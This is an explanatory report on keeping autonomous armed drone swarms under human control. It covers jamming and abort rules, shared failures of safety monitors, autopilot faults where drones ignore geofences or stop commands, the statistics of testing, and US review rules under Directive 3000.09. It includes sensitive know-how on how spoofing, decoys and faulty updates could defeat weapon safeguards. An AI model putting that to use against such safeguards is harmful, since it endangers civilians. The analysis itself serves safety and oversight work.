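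The convention sets no failure rate. A torpedo can also miss and turn back before its run ends. In October 1944, a torpedo fired by the American submarine *Tang* circled back and sank the submarine, killing 78 of the crew. Making a torpedo harmless at the end of its run could not have prevented this. Later torpedoes carried devices that shut them down if they turned too far, in effect a geofence based on direction.

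The 1996 version of the UN protocol on landmines sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10 per cent of the mines survive the first mechanism, the backup may fail in only 1 per cent of those (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). The backup is typically a battery that runs down, which can disable the mine even if the self-destruct mechanism is broken.

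The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, but exempts a weapon that meets five conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

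The first two conditions limit how much ground a weapon can cover with explosives, and the last two limit the unexploded submunitions it leaves behind. The third requires a submunition to look for a single object but not to identify it correctly, so one that mistook a harvester for its target could still meet all five conditions.

Self-destruct mechanisms have often performed worse in the field than their makers promised. In 2002, the investigative office of the US Congress examined the roughly 118,000 scatterable mines that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon put their self-destruct failure rate at one in 10,000, which would have left about 12 mines. A clearance contractor reported finding more than a thousand in its part of Kuwait alone. That is roughly a hundred times the predicted number, although it would still be well within the 10 per cent that the later protocol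 allows. Many of those mines may have had dead batteries by then, so the count doesn't show how many would have failed the 120-day test.

The M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct fuze, had a failure rate of about 1 per cent in tests. In 2007, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites in southern Lebanon and estimated that about 10 per cent had failed. The bomblets there had landed on soft ground and in vegetation, whereas tests often use hard, level ground. The treaty's five conditions set no maximum failure rate, so a mechanism like the M85's could meet the self-destruct requirement and still leave many live weapons behind.

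These standards would help with armed drones that land without exploding. If 1,000 drones came down in fields and met the protocol's limits, up to 100 could still be intact after 30 days and one could still be dangerous after 120 days. But the 100 drones in the stopping example hit the wrong targets within minutes. A rule for swarms would need a deadline of minutes, and field evidence that the mechanism meets it.

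### When the enemy jams the link

The obvious fail-safe rule, aborting whenever the link fails, conflicts with the main reason armies want autonomy, which is to keep operating without one. In *Future of battlefield AI must be built for disconnection* (Collins, 2026), Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, said that resilience comes from "designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity". If every drone turns back when it loses contact, the enemy can defeat the whole swarm with a jammer, but if the drones carry on, jamming stops the operator from correcting a mistake.

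Civilian drones already show how one disturbance can affect many aircraft at once. *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows* (Park, Mok and Au, 2026) lists four shows between 2018 and 2025 at which many drones fell from the sky. According to the paper, some of these failures have been blamed on deliberate interference and others remain unexplained. Standard autopilots respond to lost signals or low batteries by returning to the launch site, landing, hovering or stopping the motors. An enemy who knows how a swarm responds to jamming can exploit that response, for example by following returning drones to the people who launched them.

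One compromise is to let each drone finish only an attack that a person has already approved, roughly as Auterion's drones did in Florida. The drone then can't choose a new target, but nobody can call off the attack if a child walks up to the target vehicle.

The operator could also give permission that expires. If each drone needs a renewal every two minutes, brief interference doesn't end the mission, but a drone that loses contact for good can strike for at most two more minutes. If jamming cut off the 100-drone swarm just after a renewal, about ten drones would strike before the permission expired. With no such rule and enough battery for 30 minutes, about 78 would. An enemy who can jam continuously for more than two minutes can still stop the attack. A longer permission would make that harder, but it would also give the drones more time to strike if they have the wrong target.

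A third option is for the drones to fly back to where they last had contact and try to reconnect. This works against a short-range jammer but uses battery power. The drones can also relay messages for one another, so that one with a good link can pass a stop command to those without one. Both methods are meant to restore human control before the software has to act without it.

The best rule for drones that lose contact depends on what is nearby. Letting them continue may be a reasonable risk on the open sea if civilian shipping is known to be far away, but it is much harder to justify beside a village. Before launch, the commander could therefore mark out a small area where drones may finish approved attacks without a link, and a larger one where they must have contact to attack anything.

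Aborting an attack on a rocket launcher may let it fire at the commander's own troops or at a city. An army that finds its drones aborting too often may switch off the rule that makes them abort. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) warns that the line between assistance and an autonomous weapon could become a slider in the settings. A rule that soldiers leave on during jamming may therefore prevent more wrong strikes than a stricter one they disable.

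### Safety features that fail with the drone

Adding a safety feature reduces risk much less if the fault it guards against also disables the feature. Suppose a drone's navigation software would carry it over a boundary in one mission out of 1,000, and a monitor fails to stop it one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the drone makes an attack beyond the boundary once in 100,000 missions. If a tenth of the navigation errors come from a false satellite position that also deceives the monitor, the rate is about 11 in 100,000:

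0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their design. Their calculation assumes that the monitor fails independently of the computer it checks, but in a real drone the two might share a power supply or a clock signal. Separate hardware also adds weight, so they intend the design for drones heavier than ten kilograms. Many of the small, cheap drones that armies would use in a swarm couldn't carry the extra hardware. A monitor that ran on the same chip as the targeting software instead could crash along with that software.

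A stop command can fail if it uses the radio channel that the enemy is jamming. A no-strike list adds little protection if it comes from the database that supplied the wrong target. Designers can reduce this dependence by giving the safety feature its own source of information, such as a camera that checks the drone's satellite-navigation position by comparing the ground with stored images. A timer is simpler because it needs neither a position nor a radio signal.

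Software updates can introduce a fault shared by all the drones after an army has approved the design. Scaleout uses federated learning, in which drones or ground stations train the recognition software on their own data and share only the resulting changes. A central computer combines these changes and sends the new version to all the drones. Pixel Magazine reports that this could adapt the software from desert to city within a day. A mistake could spread just as quickly. If one unit's data trains the software to classify harvesters as missile launchers, other units' drones may start attacking harvesters as well.

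If the program that double-checks targets receives the same update as the recognition software, it may learn the same mistake. An army could prevent this by keeping the checking program on a version it has already tested while the recognition software continues to learn. The checker would be slower to recognise new camouflage and would reject some real targets, but a faulty update to the recognition software wouldn't make it start approving harvesters.

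## Testing before deployment: what it can find and what it can prove

A geofence or a stop command protects people only if the drone's software obeys it. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes an automated search that found 105 previously unknown flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots. Some commands skipped the geofence check, so a drone could fly toward restricted airspace. In PX4, a drone ordered to pause could keep flying to its next waypoint. These flaws don't directly crash the software, so the usual tools for catching crashes miss them.

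Engineers can find many such faults before deployment, but it is much harder to prove that the faults they miss will rarely matter. A swarm that makes no mistakes in 300 tests could still strike the wrong target in nearly 1% of missions.

### The robots and the fire exit

In a simulation, a computer works out how each drone moves and what its sensors detect, so engineers can run thousands of missions without endangering anyone. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, compared simulations of five wheeled robots that fetch jackets in a cloakroom with tests of the real robots. The robots wander at random until they find a loaded platform, then carry it to a delivery area. They must never enter a marked area in front of the fire exit, much as armed drones must stay out of a village.

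The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations and 10 detailed ones, which modelled friction and collisions and used the real robots' code. They also ran five trials with the robots themselves. Each run lasted 200 seconds. The robots broke the rule in all three kinds of test. On average, a robot was in the forbidden area for 46 seconds of a detailed simulation and 73 seconds of a real trial. The difference was larger in the buffer zone around that area, where more than one robot was present for 11 seconds in simulation and 44 seconds in reality.

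The detailed simulations therefore revealed the fault but understated it. Part of the difference may be chance, because the robots move at random and there were few runs. The cameras tracking the real robots also lost track of them 10 to 21 per cent of the time. The fault was an easy one to find, because apparently nothing in the design steered the robots away from the exit, since Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest adding a radio beacon there for the robots to avoid.

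The simple simulation assumed that the robots recognised every object correctly. Under that assumption, a simulation of armed drones could show whether they would collide or cross a boundary, but not whether they would mistake a combine harvester for a tank. Engineers can test the recognition software on computer-generated pictures, but the results depend on how closely the pictures resemble real ones.

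### Searching for failures

Most simulated missions go as planned, so a fault that requires an unusual combination of events may not appear even in thousands of them. Automated failure search, or fuzzing, deliberately creates such combinations. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues tried it on Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system their group had been developing for eight years.

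The researchers began by listing hazards, such as a drone ignoring an operator who tries to take control. Their program then simulated missions, varying the phase of flight, the operator's command, the delay before it, the wind and the GPS signal quality. It compared each flight with the correct behaviour and grouped similar failures.

The program flew 11,160 missions in 248 hours, and 77 of them failed. These failures could be grouped into 11 cases. Eight were real faults, and the other three came from errors in the rules for judging a flight. The system's developers kept working on it without seeing these results. In 18 months, they found only one of the eight faults, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

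Ordinary testing could easily miss a fault that depends on timing. When an operator tried to take manual control during take-off, the drone failed to respond in all 20 tests with a delay of up to one second, and in 13 of 20 tests with a delay of one to five seconds. With longer delays, it always responded.

The team could try six of the eight faults on a real drone, and four occurred again. In one test, a hovering drone that received a command to land began to descend, then flew on to its next waypoint. An armed drone that treated an abort command this way would resume its attack. In another test, the drone kept switching between landing and flying on until its pilot had to save it from crashing.

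Both faults that did not recur on the real drone involved geofences. In simulation, the drone ignored or delayed the operator's command after crossing the boundary, while the real drone obeyed. But the real geofence often triggered earlier than expected. An army should therefore also test its geofences in flight, since even a detailed simulator can misrepresent them.

The program chose flights likely to cause trouble, so the 77 failures don't mean that Drone Response fails in 0.7 per cent of its flights. A search that found no failures wouldn't prove a system safe either, because it covers only the kinds of events that someone has included. Chambers and colleagues examined a single system and did not test target recognition. A similar search could look for the lighting and camera angle at which recognition software gives a harvester its highest score as a tank.

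### Checking every possibility

Mathematical verification tries to establish what a swarm can do in every possible mission, not just in a sample of them. In model checking, engineers describe the swarm as a set of states and the moves between them, and a program examines every state the swarm can reach. If the swarm can break a rule, the program gives the sequence of moves that leads to the violation.

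The number of possible combinations of states grows exponentially with the size of the swarm. Each cloakroom robot is always in one of six states, such as searching, lifting a platform or avoiding an obstacle. Five robots have 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, and 50 have 6⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10³⁸. According to *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), one group of researchers who modelled each robot's controller closely could check only swarms of fewer than four robots.

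Abeywickrama and colleagues reduced the problem by counting how many robots are in each state, without tracking which ones. For 50 robots, this leaves about 3.5 million combinations, few enough for a computer to examine. For their five robots, they checked about 55 properties and again found that a robot could enter the forbidden area. But they had filled in the model with averages from their simulations, so a danger that never arose in the simulations couldn't appear in the model. Counting also discards details that may matter for an armed swarm. To check that no drone attacks after losing its own radio link, the program has to track which drone has lost contact.

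Even a correct proof applies only to the model. Programmers usually write the actual software by hand, and the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out that a proof often doesn't guarantee that the software matches the specification. The survey also describes a robot whose only fault was that its wheels didn't turn. It held the whole swarm in place, which was worse than if it had failed completely. A model in which drones either work or fail completely would miss this problem.

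For an armed swarm, verification is most useful for simple rules. Engineers might prove that no drone attacks an object the software has labelled a truck, but they can't prove that the software will label every truck correctly, because nobody can define exactly how a truck looks from the air.

### Every sequence of events

Monterey Phoenix, a modelling tool associated with the US Naval Postgraduate School, generates the possible sequences of events in a mission. An engineer lists what the drones, their operator and the environment can each do, and states which events must come before others. The tool produces every combination these rules allow, and the engineer looks for undesirable ones by reading them or by having the tool mark those that break a separate rule. For example, if two drones each fire once at the other, there are four outcomes: both survive, neither survives, only the first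 survives, or only the second survives. The number of outcomes rises steeply as the engineer adds drones.

In a master's thesis at the school, *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes*, Revill (2016) used the tool on a search-and-rescue swarm. Revill added seven failures to the basic mission: a faulty autopilot, low fuel, a broken control surface, a geofence breach, loss of GPS, loss of the link to the ground station, and loss of the link to the camera and other onboard equipment.

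The low-fuel model produced a sequence in which a drone found a possible survivor and then immediately flew home. Returning when fuel runs low is a sensible way to save a drone, but here it meant abandoning the person the swarm was looking for. Revill proposed letting the operator sacrifice the drone to keep the survivor in view, or sending the nearest drone to take over.

Comparing the failures also showed that a drone returning to its launch site first deleted its remaining waypoints if it had breached the geofence, but not if it had lost the link to its camera. With a similar inconsistency, a drone in an armed swarm could disarm itself when it aborts for one reason but stay armed when it aborts for another.

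Because the number of sequences grows so fast, Revill relied on the "small scope hypothesis", the idea that most design errors appear in small examples. With this tool, that typically means repeating each loop in the model no more than three times. Revill's adviser, Kristin Giammarco, had tested the idea in an earlier dissertation and found no behaviour at size 20 that was missing at size 3.

Larger swarms may still need separate tests. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that in simulations of 5, 10 and 15 drones, its search found more weaknesses as the swarms grew. The larger swarms may simply have contained more instances of the same weakness, so this result doesn't show that small models miss any. But some situations can't occur in a small model. A model with three drones, for example, can't include three mistaken scouts outvoting two correct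 ones.

Revill left communication between drones for later research, so the model could not show one scout's mistake spreading to the others. The seven failures also don't include a wrong target. In the code for the basic mission, the operator can decide that an object a drone is tracking isn't a target, but there is no event for telling the drone. This would waste some time in a rescue swarm, but in an armed swarm the missing event would be the order to call off the strike.

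A list of every possible sequence also covers only the events someone has included in the model. Revill recounts a military exercise in 2010 in which a hawk attacked and disabled a small drone during a demonstration for senior officials. A model would have included that sequence only if an engineer had thought of birds.

### Ukraine's trials with a moving vehicle

Field trials avoid the simplifications of a model, but they are expensive, so armies can run far fewer of them. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes 2026 trials of automatic guidance systems from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed,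 and their systems were recommended for procurement.

These trials measured whether a drone could hit a vehicle. Neither the ministry's account nor LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) mentions civilian vehicles, friendly vehicles, decoys or a count of false alarms. If the armoured vehicle was the only vehicle on the range, a drone that attacked anything that moved could have passed.

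The ministry says a person still decides whether to strike. The trial was a reasonable test of a drone that only has to catch a vehicle its pilot has chosen, but it provides hardly any evidence about how well a drone would choose a target itself. The accounts of the trial don't mention jamming, although the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* reports electronic warfare in a separate trial with eight manufacturers.

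Three attempts are also too few to measure accuracy well. If a drone hits with probability *p*, its chance of at least two hits in three attempts is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. A drone that hits half the time would therefore have a 50 per cent chance of passing, and one that hits 70 per cent of the time would have a 78 per cent chance.

A better trial would add tractors, ambulances and friendly vehicles, and fail any drone that attacked one. It should still require hits on the right vehicle, because otherwise a drone that never attacked anything would pass.

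### The rule of three

If a swarm attacks no wrong targets in *n* trials, its error rate could still be above zero. To find how high it could be, assume that each trial has the same probability *p* of an error and that the trials are independent. The chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 5 per cent when

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

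*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, testers who see no errors in *n* trials can state with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were any higher, they would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no errors.

| Clean trials | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

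The first figure comes from the exact equation because the shortcut doesn't work for so few trials. It means that even if Ukraine's trials had included a tractor beside the armoured vehicle, and a company's drone had ignored the tractor all three times, the drone might still attack tractors more often than not. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, an army would need about 30,000 clean trials, which would take more than four years at 20 a day.

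Developers of driverless cars have the same problem. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers in the United States, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

A swarm also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 1 per cent, it has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without an error. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. If testers allow one error, they need about 474 trials to show a rate below 1 per cent.

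Each trial has to give the swarm a real chance to make the mistake. In the district where targets are rare, the software needs to mistake fewer than roughly one ordinary vehicle in a thousand for a target. Showing that it meets this rate would take tests on about 3,000 different ordinary vehicles with no errors. Three thousand pictures of one tractor would not be enough, because software that recognises the tractor in the first picture will probably recognise it in most of the others.

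### Eight drones in one flight

Drones on the same flight share their software, the ground below and the weather, so their errors are likely to coincide. Testing whole swarms may therefore save an army less time than the number of decisions suggests. If eight drones each decide whether to attack in each of 200 flights, they make 1,600 decisions. With no errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.19 per cent on the error rate, but the rule assumes that errors are independent.

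Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if the drones' errors are independent and 1 if all eight are always right or wrong together. If each decision has a variance of *σ*², the total for *m* independent decisions has a variance of *mσ*². Correlation adds *ρσ*² for every ordered pair of drones, and there are *m*(*m* − 1) such pairs, so the variance becomes

*mσ*²(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

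The decisions are therefore worth fewer independent ones by the factor in the large brackets. For *k* flights of *m* drones, the equivalent number is

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,600/(1 + 7 × 0.5) = 1,600/4.5, or about 356 decisions. The upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.19 to 0.84 per cent.

| Correlation within a flight | Equivalent independent decisions | Upper limit on error rate |
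|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 0.19% |
| 0.1 | 941 | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | 356 | 0.84% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% |

Adding drones to each flight would hardly help. With 80 drones instead of eight, the army would record 16,000 decisions, but at a correlation of 0.5 they would provide only as much information as about 395 independent decisions. With eight drones, the army would need 900 flights instead of 200 to get the limit back down to 0.19 per cent.

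The formula is approximate because correlation doesn't fully describe how errors cluster. Suppose all eight drones share one judgement on half the flights and decide independently on the others. The correlation is again 0.5, but 200 clean flights would give a limit of 0.33 per cent. An army that doesn't know how its drones' errors cluster should use a more cautious figure, up to the 1.5 per cent for complete correlation.

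A trial with no errors can't show how correlated the drones' errors are. Testers could estimate the correlation by lowering the attack threshold in some recorded flights until the drones report many false targets, then counting how often several drones pick the same one. This would be only a rough estimate, because the correlation might be different at the normal threshold.

### Places, enemies and updates

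The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble future missions. Suppose an army runs 300 clean trials on open ground, but a fifth of its missions will be in villages. The trials put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the open-ground error rate but no limit on the rate in villages. Without other evidence, the overall limit would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21 per cent. The true rate would probably be far lower, but recognition software can do much worse in unfamiliar places, so the army can't assume that the open-ground result applies in villages. To show an error rate below 1 per cent in each of ten combinations of terrain and weather, it would need about 300 clean trials for each, or 3,000 in total.

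An enemy makes random trials even less representative. If one in 10,000 ways of covering a vehicle fools the software, a test of 300 chosen at random has only a 3 per cent chance of including it, but an enemy who finds that covering can use it on every vehicle. Ukrainian officials said they could read the code in a drone recovered in Zaporizhzhia, so an army has to expect an enemy to search captured software for failures. Before deployment, the army can have its own team search as an enemy would, but if that team finds nothing, the enemy may still succeed with more time or a better idea.

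Software updates cause a different problem, because earlier trials tested a program no longer in use. During the 18 months in which Drone Response's developers found one of the eight faults, they changed their code 889 times, or more than once a day. If every change invalidated all earlier results, even a series of 300 trials would never finish.

That would be too strict for most software. Only 147 of the 889 changes mentioned a flight mode or a mission state, and a new colour on the operator's screen does not affect how a drone recognises tanks. But small additions can introduce faults, and the developers found one that came with a new feature for sending drones back to recharge.

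Neural networks are harder to retest selectively. Retraining one on pictures of snow can change settings throughout the network, so it may also start treating harvesters differently. Engineers can run each new version on the same recorded footage and compare the results. But if they keep adjusting the software until it passes, it may become good at that footage in particular, so testers should keep some recordings that the developers never see.

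### Testing the parts

Since nobody can fly enough complete missions, engineers often test components separately and calculate how the whole system will behave. In the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, each drone has two navigation channels, and each is assumed to fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate in flight would take 300 million hours without a double failure, or about 34,000 years for a single drone. Engineers can demonstrate the rate for one channel with 30,000 failure-free hours, which 100 test units could complete in less than two weeks.

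Like the calculation for the safety monitor, this one depends on the two channels failing independently. If just 1 per cent of one channel's failures also disable the other, both fail about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as calculated, and testing each channel by itself can't reveal this. Interactions between components can also cause faults, as in Drone Response, where several came from the way the mission software and the autopilot worked together.

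Testing components is still the most practical way to check for recognition errors across a large number of cases. Unarmed flights like those Jacques describes can film tens of thousands of vehicles, and the software can process the recordings again after every update. If the flights cover realistic places, this is much better evidence about false alarms than a few dozen strikes on a range. The army still has to test whether the drones respond properly to a correct report, for example by removing an ambulance from every drone's target list.

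### Learning from the first missions

An army can also deploy a swarm in stages, starting with a few missions where a mistake would do little harm. This produces evidence from real use, but people near the missions bear the risk. After *n* trials without a wrong strike, the error rate could still be close to 3/*n*, so the next *n* missions could include about three wrong strikes on average. To keep that average to 0.3, the army can fly only *n*/10 missions next.

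Starting from 300 clean trials and increasing the total by a tenth at each stage, the army would need about 48 stages without an error to reach 30,000. If it doubled the total each time, it would need only seven, but each stage could include as many as three wrong strikes. Early missions over the open sea would be safer but provide little evidence about how the swarm would perform over villages.

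The army could reduce the risk by having a person choose every target during the first stages while the software only records what it would have attacked. Each disagreement would be worth investigating, whether the person or the software was wrong. This would give the army evidence from real battlefields without letting the software cause extra deaths, and it seems the best way to find conditions the earlier tests missed. It works only while the drones can send pictures, so it would provide less evidence about missions under heavy jamming.

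Monitoring after full release can catch problems that appear later, including those caused by a faulty update. If an update raised the rate of wrong strikes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the army could expect three wrong strikes in the next 300. At the old rate, the chance of three or more would be only about 0.4 per cent, so the army would have good reason to stop using the swarm, but the swarm would already have hit three wrong targets. If the army could establish the result of only a third of its strikes, it would typically need 900 strikes to find three wrong ones, and by then about nine would have hit wrong targets.

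Counting false alarms as well as wrong strikes would give an earlier warning. If people or other safeguards stop 19 out of every 20 mistaken attacks, the army has 20 times as many mistakes to count as it would from wrong strikes alone, and could notice the faulty update after about 15 strikes instead of 300. The army would have to record every refused target and every attack the software called off, then check which of those targets had been real.

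## Who must approve a swarm before it is used

For many autonomous weapons in the United States, three senior Pentagon officials judge whether the evidence from trials is enough. They apply Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version dates from January 2023.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Testing has to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing a swarm that chooses its own targets on a range with one armoured vehicle and no tractors would hardly meet that standard. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could include one scout drone's false report redirecting every attack drone.

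But the directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of trials. It requires "sufficient confidence" and has the Pentagon's research chief oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. One set of officials could accept 300 trials without an error, which would not rule out an error rate of 1 per cent, while another could insist on 30,000.

A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get new input from an operator before continuing. A drone without a radio link can't get that input, so it has to stop once it reaches its limits. The directive doesn't require a link inside those limits. The armoured ambulance that enters the wood before the deadline is inside the permitted area at a permitted time, so this provision wouldn't protect it. The provision also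 wouldn't stop a drone that a false satellite signal has put on the wrong side of the boundary.

The robustness requirement covers such manipulation. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure and calls for cybersecurity and protection against tampering. Here too, officials set the "acceptable levels" of risk that it allows.

The rules for controls and displays are more specific, and require a display to show clearly what the operator needs to do and what the system will do by itself. Such a display might have helped the Patriot crew in Iraq whose battery fired in automatic mode when they apparently meant only to make it ready.

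Before an army fields a weapon, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Each correction then needs testing to check that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. A change in how the weapon moves between operating states, such as from searching to attacking, may require a new operational test of the whole system. Retraining the recognition software doesn't necessarily affect those states, so it might not lead to a full retest. The armed services must also monitor for other changes that call for more testing, but someone has to recognise retraining as one of them.

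These reviews would not have caught the mistakes in Belgrade and Minab, because officials review the weapon long before anyone writes the order or the target file for a particular attack. They do have to verify that the weapon's method of selecting targets and the army's plans for using it account for "risks to non-targets". They could therefore refuse a swarm whose target descriptions can't include an exception for a red cross, but they can't check the maps used in later attacks.

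### Senior review and its exceptions

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it is fielded, and for that one the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

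Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, so a swarm designed to attack only the particular vehicles an operator has selected could be exempt. If the same swarm also had a mode for attacking any armoured vehicle in a square, it would need approval.

Another exception covers supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships by destroying incoming objects. The Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, appears to fit this description. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review, but the three officials don't examine the results.

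The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, which could leave out part of a swarm. The commander's four scouts carry no weapons, but their reports determine where the eight attack drones go. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system to include related equipment, so reviewers could treat the scouts, the attack drones and the coordination software as one system. The broader definition that CSIS proposes would remove the doubt about whether the scouts are covered.

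The directive also does not cover experiments. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive did not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. He added that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause doesn't mention the separate requirements for testing and legal review, so a swarm with a waiver should still undergo both. But it would skip review by the three officials who might say that the tests were too few or too easy.

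Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

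### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. He gave the order in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), where he also told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Many recognition programs could not meet this standard if it were taken literally, because their accuracy often drops sharply in unfamiliar places.

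Another provision requires that no company be able to disable or materially change an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a manufacturer from sending a faulty update to every drone unannounced. It would also prevent a manufacturer from grounding the drones by itself if it discovered a dangerous flaw, so the army would need a quick way to receive the warning and act on it.

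Three months after the deadline, no updated directive appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell what has changed, if anything. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without releasing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, it must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but that doesn't oblige it to tell the public.

### Mistakes an enemy provokes

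A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would keep a hurried revision from endangering American troops, allies and civilians. Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into harming them. The United States depends on other countries for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and a government might withdraw both if an American strike killed its soldiers or citizens.

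A low average error rate offers little protection against an enemy who has found a way to fool the software and can choose when to do it. The enemy might park a decoy tank beside an allied convoy, or send a false satellite signal that moves the swarm's attack area over a busy road.

The 2023 directive requires tests against an adaptive enemy. An update that shortened those tests would weaken the defence Gallego is worried about. A faster process wouldn't necessarily weaken it, because a team might learn more from two weeks of trying to deceive a swarm than from a year of flying it over an empty range.

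Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat, how often it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. The letter set a deadline of 26 June. When NOTUS interviewed Gallego the week after the letter, Hegseth's office had not replied.

### What Congress has required and proposed

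Congress has added three reporting duties in successive annual defence acts. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires changes to the directive to be reported, and the 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Under the 2026 act, whose text appears in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. This duty also applies to any directive that replaces the current one.

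The notice can arrive a month after the waiver, when the swarm may already have flown many missions. The law doesn't let the committees veto the waiver, but the notice can still lead to hearings or funding cuts. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon doesn't have to send a new notice if it extends a waiver beyond the expected period, so an emergency exception could last for years with little scrutiny.

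In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much more detailed rules as part of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists the main requirements. People would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

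These records could do more to reduce wrong strikes than the bill's better-known phrase, "ultimate human responsibility". Naming a responsible commander gives that person a reason to be careful and lets investigators know whom to question, but it doesn't help anyone distinguish a harvester from a tank. Before a drone kills a farmer, a repository of near misses could reveal that the software keeps confusing the two vehicles. The right to take manual control is less dependable because using it requires a working radio link.

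According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Senator Mark Kelly added the responsibility provision, and the committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill, partly because of its cost.

The bill would also write the existing review into law, but the committee's text doesn't mention the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues think it's unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the review. Liang reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. That office would have to check that the weapons work under realistic conditions, so stricter rules won't help much if it can't afford the trials.

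The House committee's version would give the Pentagon more freedom. It would require an updated policy within a year of the bill becoming law, with procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. The House and Senate each released a new text of the defence bill on 8 December, and differences remain, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Congress can therefore still change or drop the June provisions.

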